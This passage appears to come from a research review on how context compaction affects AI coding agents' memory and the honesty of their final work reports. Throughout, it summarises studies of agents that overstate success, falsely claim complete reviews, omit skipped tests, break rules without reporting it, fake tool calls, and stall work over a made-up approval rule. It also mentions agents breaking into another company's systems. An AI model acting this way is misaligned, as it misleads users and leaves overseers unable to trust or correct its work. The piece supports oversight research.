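The transcript is the most complete record, but the last entry may not be readable even there. Salle and colleagues note that the reasoning items from OpenAI's models carry encrypted content and that some of Anthropic's reasoning blocks are redacted. A scaffold can store these and return them to the model, but a person who opens the file may not be able to read them. If the payment agent's guess about UTC appeared only in its reasoning, the owner might never find it.

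The notes column is the easiest to improve. The rule, the failed attempt and the assumption would each take one line, provided the agent records each one when it comes up rather than when it reconstructs the session afterwards.

### Facts that an agent can see only once

Some losses from the context window are harmless because the agent can get the information back. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, separates recoverable from unrecoverable losses using short artificial tasks. During a series of routine steps, the agent learns a fact that it must use at a later step to choose among ten options. In some versions it can use a step to look the fact up again, while in others the fact appears only once.

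Lencevicius compared a scaffold that keeps the full history with one that keeps only the latest turns, up to 24,000 tokens. He fixed the main hypothesis and the test for it before the first paid run, with gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. He later repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5. In these episodes the environment showed the fact directly, and it lay too far back for the shortened window to include it:

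| Model | What the window contains | Correct when a lookup was possible (of 200) | Correct without a lookup (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Full history | 200 | 200 |
| gpt-6-luna | Latest turns only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Full history | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Latest turns only | 200 | 0 |

The main result is the difference between two losses. For gpt-6-luna, shortening the history cost 92.5 percentage points when the fact was gone for good and nothing when it wasn't:

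> (100 − 7.5) − (100 − 100) = 92.5 points

The large loss follows from the design, as Lencevicius acknowledges, since an agent can't recall a fact that is no longer available. The zero is the useful finding. gpt-6-luna used the lookup 201 times in 200 episodes with the shortened history and never with the full history. With the shortened history, it also used about 1.3 times as many tokens on the lookups and the step where it needed the fact. The shortened history cost four times as much money, despite using fewer tokens overall, because dropping old turns meant that less of the text qualified for the provider's lower rate for cached input.

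The same contrast helps explain why the coding agents in CompAct-Bench could fix most bugs from their edited files alone, since files hold facts that an agent can look up again.

In 400 episodes where the fact was lost, including some where the agent had to work it out from clues, gpt-6-luna picked an answer in 387 and was right in 31. Haiku 5.5 never picked one. The experiment counts both behaviours as failures, but a missing answer shows the user that something went wrong, while a guess looks like any other answer.

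The distinction is less clear in the payment example. In principle, the agent can recover the installed version, the login failure and the owner's rule. But in Lencevicius's tasks, the agent reaches a question it can't answer, which shows that information is missing. The payment agent reaches no such question, because it can finish the upgrade in the billing folder without needing to know whether there was a rule.

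Other facts are available only once. If the agent overwrites a customer's record without saving the old value, or sees an error that a server never produces again, it can recover the value or the error only from the transcript or a note. The same is true of the fact that the UTC conversion began as a guess. The agent can still find out whether the timestamps are in UTC, but no file will show that it hadn't checked.

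### Whether agents write down what they will need

Lencevicius also tested adding one sentence to the system prompt that invited the agent to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward. With the shortened history and no lookup, gpt-6-luna's success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes still contained the fact in only 21.5% of episodes, and in those it used the fact every time. The rest of its successes are about what guessing would produce. The problem was therefore that it usually didn't write the fact down. An agent that doesn't know which detail will matter later may not record the right one, even when invited to.

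A version that replaced old turns with a written summary, and kept the invitation, succeeded in 92% of episodes where the agent had derived the fact from clues, but in only 43% where the environment had shown it. The model apparently kept its own conclusions more reliably than things it had seen once. If that holds for real work, a rule that an owner mentions in passing is more likely to be lost than a conclusion the agent reached itself. But Lencevicius labels this comparison exploratory, and it comes from one model on artificial tasks.

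The paper's second experiment uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. Gemini 3.8 Flash played four of them under several scaffolds. It averaged 9 out of 100 when the scaffold dropped the oldest turns, 63 when it summarised them and invited the model to write notes, and 36 when it only summarised them.

The evidence that one sentence produced a gain of 27 points is thin, because only one run was counted per game and scaffold. In one game, Lencevicius raised the limit on summary length and replaced a run that had scored 71 with one that scored 18. If the earlier run is counted, the gain falls to 13 points. Two runs of another set-up on the same game differed by 40 points.

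### Saving the full transcript for the agent

If notes miss things because the agent can't predict what it will need, one alternative is to save everything. Salle and colleagues tested this with a scaffold that wrote the complete message history, including every tool call and its output, to a file before each compaction. The summary included the file's location, so in principle no information was lost.

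Their comparison of compaction methods showed that it didn't raise task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench, though with so few runs some of that fall may be chance. Lencevicius cites another negative result, a study of coding agents by Fan and colleagues in which making removed content recoverable didn't improve accuracy.

One reason the files might not help is their size. The scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens, so a single saved history could be about that long. An agent that read the whole file would fill its window again and trigger another compaction. With ordinary summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run at this threshold, which would produce up to about 4.5 million tokens of saved history (28 × 160,000). An agent can search such a file instead of reading it, but it has to know which word to search for.

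The agent also needs a reason to search, and the payment summary doesn't give it one, even when the agent knows where the file is. The lookups in Lencevicius's tasks show that models will readily retrieve something they know they lack, but not that a model would open a log just in case.

Salle and colleagues don't report how often their agents opened the saved files, so their result has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have ignored the files, in which case a better prompt might help. Or they may have read them and gained nothing, because these benchmarks leave most of the necessary information in the workspace. Counting file accesses would be easy and would distinguish between these explanations. Task scores would also miss some of the files' benefit, since an agent that learned from them that a test had been skipped, and honestly reported it, would score no higher.

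When Salle and colleagues' scaffold cleared an old tool output, it left the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]" beside the call, so the agent could see that the output was missing. Calling the tool again works for reading a file, but rerunning a test gives the current result, not the earlier one. To help the agent recover the earlier result, the placeholder would need to point to its place in the saved transcript.

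Summaries could use the same technique. A line such as "Installed 4.2, then went back to 4.1; details in steps 40 to 52 of the log" is short and gives the agent a reason to check the log and a place to start. It can't help with the integration tests, though, because the log has no step to point to.

### Saving the full transcript for somebody else

An owner or another model can also start from the original instructions and search the transcript for answers to specific questions, such as whether the agent edited anything in the billing folder or ever ran the integration tests. The answers don't depend on what the agent remembers, so the transcript is worth keeping even if it never improves a task score.

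Salle and colleagues used such a search to find cheating on ProgramBench. A program first picked out suspicious commands, such as downloads, and suspicious files in the submission. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether they amounted to an attempt to break a rule and cited its evidence. The researchers looked for that evidence in the log to see when the violation began, and could locate it for 80 of the 96 runs that broke a rule. When the violations began, many of the agents' summaries no longer contained the rule, so those agents couldn't have done the same check from their context windows.

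The other 16 runs show that a stored log doesn't guarantee an answer. The program's first search produced mostly false alarms by design, so a model had to read each result in context. Confirming that something didn't happen is harder still, because the auditor has to know every form it could have taken. An agent might run the integration tests through a script with an unrelated name, and an auditor who searched for the usual test command would wrongly conclude that they were skipped.

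Such checks can run while the agent is still working. After every compaction, a scaffold with the owner's messages and the full log could search the log for edits to the billing folder and put the result into the agent's window. The agent would then learn about a violation that its summary could not have revealed, while there was still time to undo it.

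## What a shortened record does to the agent's final report

The shop's owner will probably never search the transcript, and will learn what happened from the agent's final message. Several studies from 2026 measure how accurate such reports are, but none measures how much of the inaccuracy comes from compaction, so that has to be inferred.

### How accurate work reports are

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues also used. They called a claim unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or if it went beyond them. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share may be higher, because claims they couldn't settle didn't count against a report.

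The analysis of what agents get wrong used a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

| Kind of error | Share of the 339 claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | "Done", after the agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3 | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a code check had run |
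| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4 | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

Some claims appear in more than one row. The 69.3% describes errors that users noticed, so it isn't the share of reports that overstate success. Users can notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation, which may inflate the figure in the first row.

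Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured what reports in SWE-chat leave out. Their omission score is the share of the agent's actions that no claim in the report refers to:

> omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions)

A score of 0 means the report mentions every action, and 1 means it mentions none. The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

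The score makes the omissions sound worse than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A session of that size can't score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, even if one claim, such as "edited six files", covers several actions. The score also doesn't count skipped steps, because a step the agent never took isn't among its actions. Only about 5% of the claims in these reports stated that the agent had *not* done something.

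Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the sequence of actions that each report implied with the agent's stated plan and with its log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this link may arise because both measures use the same log. A summary that kept the plan but left out the departure from it would also make a report more like the plan, but the study doesn't separate sessions with compaction from those without.

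In a third study, a controlled experiment titled *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the unopened files (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

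### Misreports with the record still in view

Smyth and colleagues chose sets of files that fit in every model's context window. The largest set filled 76% of the smallest window, so an agent that read every file might still have triggered a compaction once its reasoning and repeated reads were added to the context. But the files for one task, a security audit, came to only 17,381 tokens, or 3.5% of that window. Most of the defects that agents missed in that task were in runs with misleading reports, and compaction can hardly explain those.

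The paper mentions "failures to retain or synthesize findings" as a possible reason why an agent reads evidence of a defect and then doesn't report it, but Smyth and colleagues suspect that the false claims of completeness come from training that rewards the appearance of finished work. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read, so forgotten findings could account for at most the other 16.8%.

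Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, separate what an agent knows from what it reports. They wrote 4,799 usable questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, covering matters such as failures, decisions and risks. They then put the same questions to the agent itself and to other models that saw more or less of its record:

| Who answered | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
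| The agent, with its own history | 93.6 |
| A model that read the full record | 92.7 |
| A model that read everything shown in the terminal | 73.6 |
| A model that read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0 |

In one task, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. It could have told the user, but its progress reports didn't convey the condition that triggered the error. The difference between the full record and the reports was still 34.8 points at the end of 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the bug. Some questions were about details few users would want, but the difference was 36.1 points even on questions that two models both rated as relevant to supervision.

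Showing an agent its record just before it reports doesn't solve the problem either. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, did this with agents that had acted without authorisation, and the rate of one kind of false report fell only from 80% to 71%.

The rates in these studies therefore can't be attributed to compaction, though compaction could still make reports worse. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. The payment summary would be just as accurate if the agent had run the integration tests. Unless an agent continuing from that summary looks outside it, the agent can honestly report that it doesn't know whether the tests ran, but not that they didn't. Compaction thus reduces how much an agent can disclose, but the studies above show that agents often disclose much less than they could.

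A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues hints at what a shortened record might do. They either barred six models from using subagents, which are separate agents that take over parts of a task, or required their use. Subagents usually return a condensed account of their work, so the main agent has to report on reading it mostly didn't do itself.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
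|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, claimed to be complete (%) | 60.5 | 50.3 |
| Of these, gap not mentioned (%) | 20.2 | 43.5 |

Agents with subagents made fewer false claims of completeness but were about twice as likely not to mention a gap at all. We would expect this if the main agent couldn't see the gap. But reviews with subagents also covered more of the files on average, so the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook.

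### A test that would separate the causes

No published study appears to have compared what an agent discloses about its own work before and after compaction. The closest design is in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026), which replays the same run with and without compaction but evaluates the agent's next actions and task success, not its final report. Jarmak recommends a similar pairing for comparing compaction methods, in which the scaffold rebuilds the shortened history from the same raw log. Otherwise, a tool timeout or evidence that the agent ignored could be mistaken for an effect of compaction.

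The same approach would work for reports:

1. **List the deviations.** Researchers collect finished runs and list every skipped step, broken rule, abandoned attempt and unchecked assumption from the full log. They can create some of these on purpose, for example by withholding the credentials for a test server.
2. **Write the report from different records.** The same model receives the same request for a report three times. It works once from the full transcript, once from a compaction summary, and once from that summary with the missing deviations put back by hand.
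3. **Score each deviation.** A judge who doesn't know which record the model had marks whether the report discloses the deviation, mentions it without identifying it as a deviation, leaves it out or denies it.
4. **Ask directly.** After the report, the researchers ask the model about each deviation on the list.

The scoring adapts categories from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which examines what agents report after they break a rule. In 20 runs where gpt-oss-120b broke a rule, it falsely reported compliance seven times and described the action without calling it a violation nine times. An agent that no longer has the rule in its context can, at best, describe the action without calling it a violation.

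The direct questions follow Xu and colleagues, and would show whether the model no longer knew about a deviation or knew and didn't say. If a summary keeps a share *k* of the deviations, and the agent reports a share *d* of those it keeps, then

> share disclosed after compaction = k × d

Suppose agents disclose 40% of their deviations when they have the full transcript, and summaries keep half of those deviations. If agents also disclose 40% of the deviations that the summaries keep, and none of the ones they drop, overall disclosure falls to 20%. Compaction would then account for 20 of the 80 percentage points that go unreported, and the other 60 would go unreported even with the full transcript.

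But *d* may well be higher with a summary, because a deviation is easier to notice in a short text than in a history of 100,000 tokens. If *d* rose to 80%, agents would disclose 40% of deviations with either the summary or the full history. The version with the deviations put back would measure this effect directly, because it includes every deviation on the list.

Summaries of the same history vary a lot, so the test would need several for each run. It would also measure only the effect on the report. In real work, an agent that has lost a rule from its context may then break it, adding a deviation that the full history might have prevented.

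### When one report becomes the next session's notes

Suppose the payment agent ran only some quick tests but ended its report in the progress file with "all tests pass". This can mislead the next session, just as the same claim in a commit message can. If the owner asks a week later what has changed in the shop, an agent in a fresh window may relay its notes accurately and still wrongly report that the new payment library is fully tested.

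Yang and colleagues warn that nobody may ever recheck a claim that gets past its first reader, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the actions behind it. They leave measuring how often such claims spread to future research.

A summary can also change a rule. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies handoff summaries that contain permissions or requirements contradicted by the record. In its example, a rejected request becomes a standing requirement for approval. The next agent treats the summary as its own notes, often without any person having read it, and might stop work and report that it is waiting for an approval nobody required. The paper also cites an experiment by Remedios and colleagues in which a misaligned coding agent could plant invented facts in its summaries because nobody monitored them.

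*Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks. Some short notes kept the general story but left out an exact test command or a warning. In one task, structured notes left it unclear what the first agent had validated, and the next agent failed with those notes but succeeded with the full log. The paper's prompt therefore tells the successor to treat the notes as evidence to verify. The successor can check a claim like "all tests pass" by running the tests again, but that won't show whether somebody else ran them last week or why that person chose version 4.1.

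*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) finds that a model may repeat an operation even when the handoff message correctly records it as complete. Rerunning a test is harmless, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. The study covers only single handoffs, and notes that in a series, each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

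Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that checks a report before anybody relies on it. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the record of the work that led up to it, but nothing that happened afterwards.
2. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict, guided by the kinds of error in the first table above.
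3. It compares each claim with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, quoting the evidence and giving a reason.

They tested it on 2,356 claims that they had labelled themselves. For each label, two rates matter. Precision is the share of the claims given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the claims deserving it that the program finds. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

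FaithDetector's F1 score was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%. The same model scored 80.42% when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector performed worse on unfaithful claims than its average suggests, with a recall of 86.98% and a precision of 90.93%. Together with the other rates, these figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector caught about 420 of them, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. It correctly flagged an agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll", because the user had to press a "Load more" button. One of the false alarms was raised because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that a successful installation normally creates.

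A larger limit is that FaithDetector checks only what a report claims. The payment agent's report would pass without mentioning the integration tests, because its statement "Version 4.1 is installed and six files use the new interface" is true. Yang and colleagues note that rewarding agents in training only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the list of required steps, as in the subtraction described earlier.

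The check also needs an uncompacted log. If FaithDetector received only the agent's compacted window, it would find nothing to contradict "all tests pass". If the summary contained that claim, the report would appear to have support. Checking a claim inherited from an earlier session also requires that session's log. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the agent itself needs access to the original evidence. If an agent carries forward only its conclusion about the cause of a bug and a later test contradicts that conclusion, the agent needs the original observations to see where it went wrong.

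The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Writing a deviation down when it happens

An agent can record a deviation as it occurs or try to recall it when writing the final report. No study has directly compared these approaches, but Xu and colleagues' results show that a final report does little to fill earlier gaps. They collected reports at four points in each task, the last after asking the agent to assess the remaining risks. By then, reports failed to convey an average of 22.3 facts, 18.9 of which dated from earlier turns.

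Asking the agent for a more specific report at the end can help. Xu and colleagues added different kinds of summary to the agent's reports and tested how well a reader could answer questions whose answers couldn't be guessed. An ordinary summary raised the score only from 1.7% to 3.1%. A summary that targeted the kinds of information reports usually lack raised it to about 60%, but was more than three times as long. When limited to roughly the ordinary summary's length, it raised the score to 11%. But an agent can draw only on what is still in its context window or in records it can look up.

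When an agent writes an entry right after doing the work, the evidence is still in its context window. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. The payment agent could easily write all of this just after its quick tests, but perhaps not three compactions later.

Early entries can still be incomplete or dishonest. Lencevicius's agent usually left out the fact it would need, even when invited to take notes. An agent that misreports its work while it can see the full record may also misreport it in a file. The scaffold can write some entries itself, for example when a command fails or the agent edits a folder the owner has put off limits.

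Skipping a step doesn't trigger anything in the scaffold, so the scaffold has to prompt the agent at a fixed point. When the agent marks a step as finished or moves on to the next one, the scaffold could require either a pointer to the evidence or a reason the step wasn't done. The payment agent would then have to explain why it hadn't run the integration tests while its context still showed that the credentials were missing.

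Entries also go out of date. If the owner supplies the credentials and the tests pass, an old entry would lead the agent to report a gap that no longer exists. Yang and colleagues suggest that a correction should name the claim it revises, so a new entry could mark the old one as resolved without erasing it. They haven't tested whether any of this changes what readers of a report decide. The experiment proposed above could at least test whether it changes the reports if it included a version in which the agent has both the summary and a file of entries written during the work.
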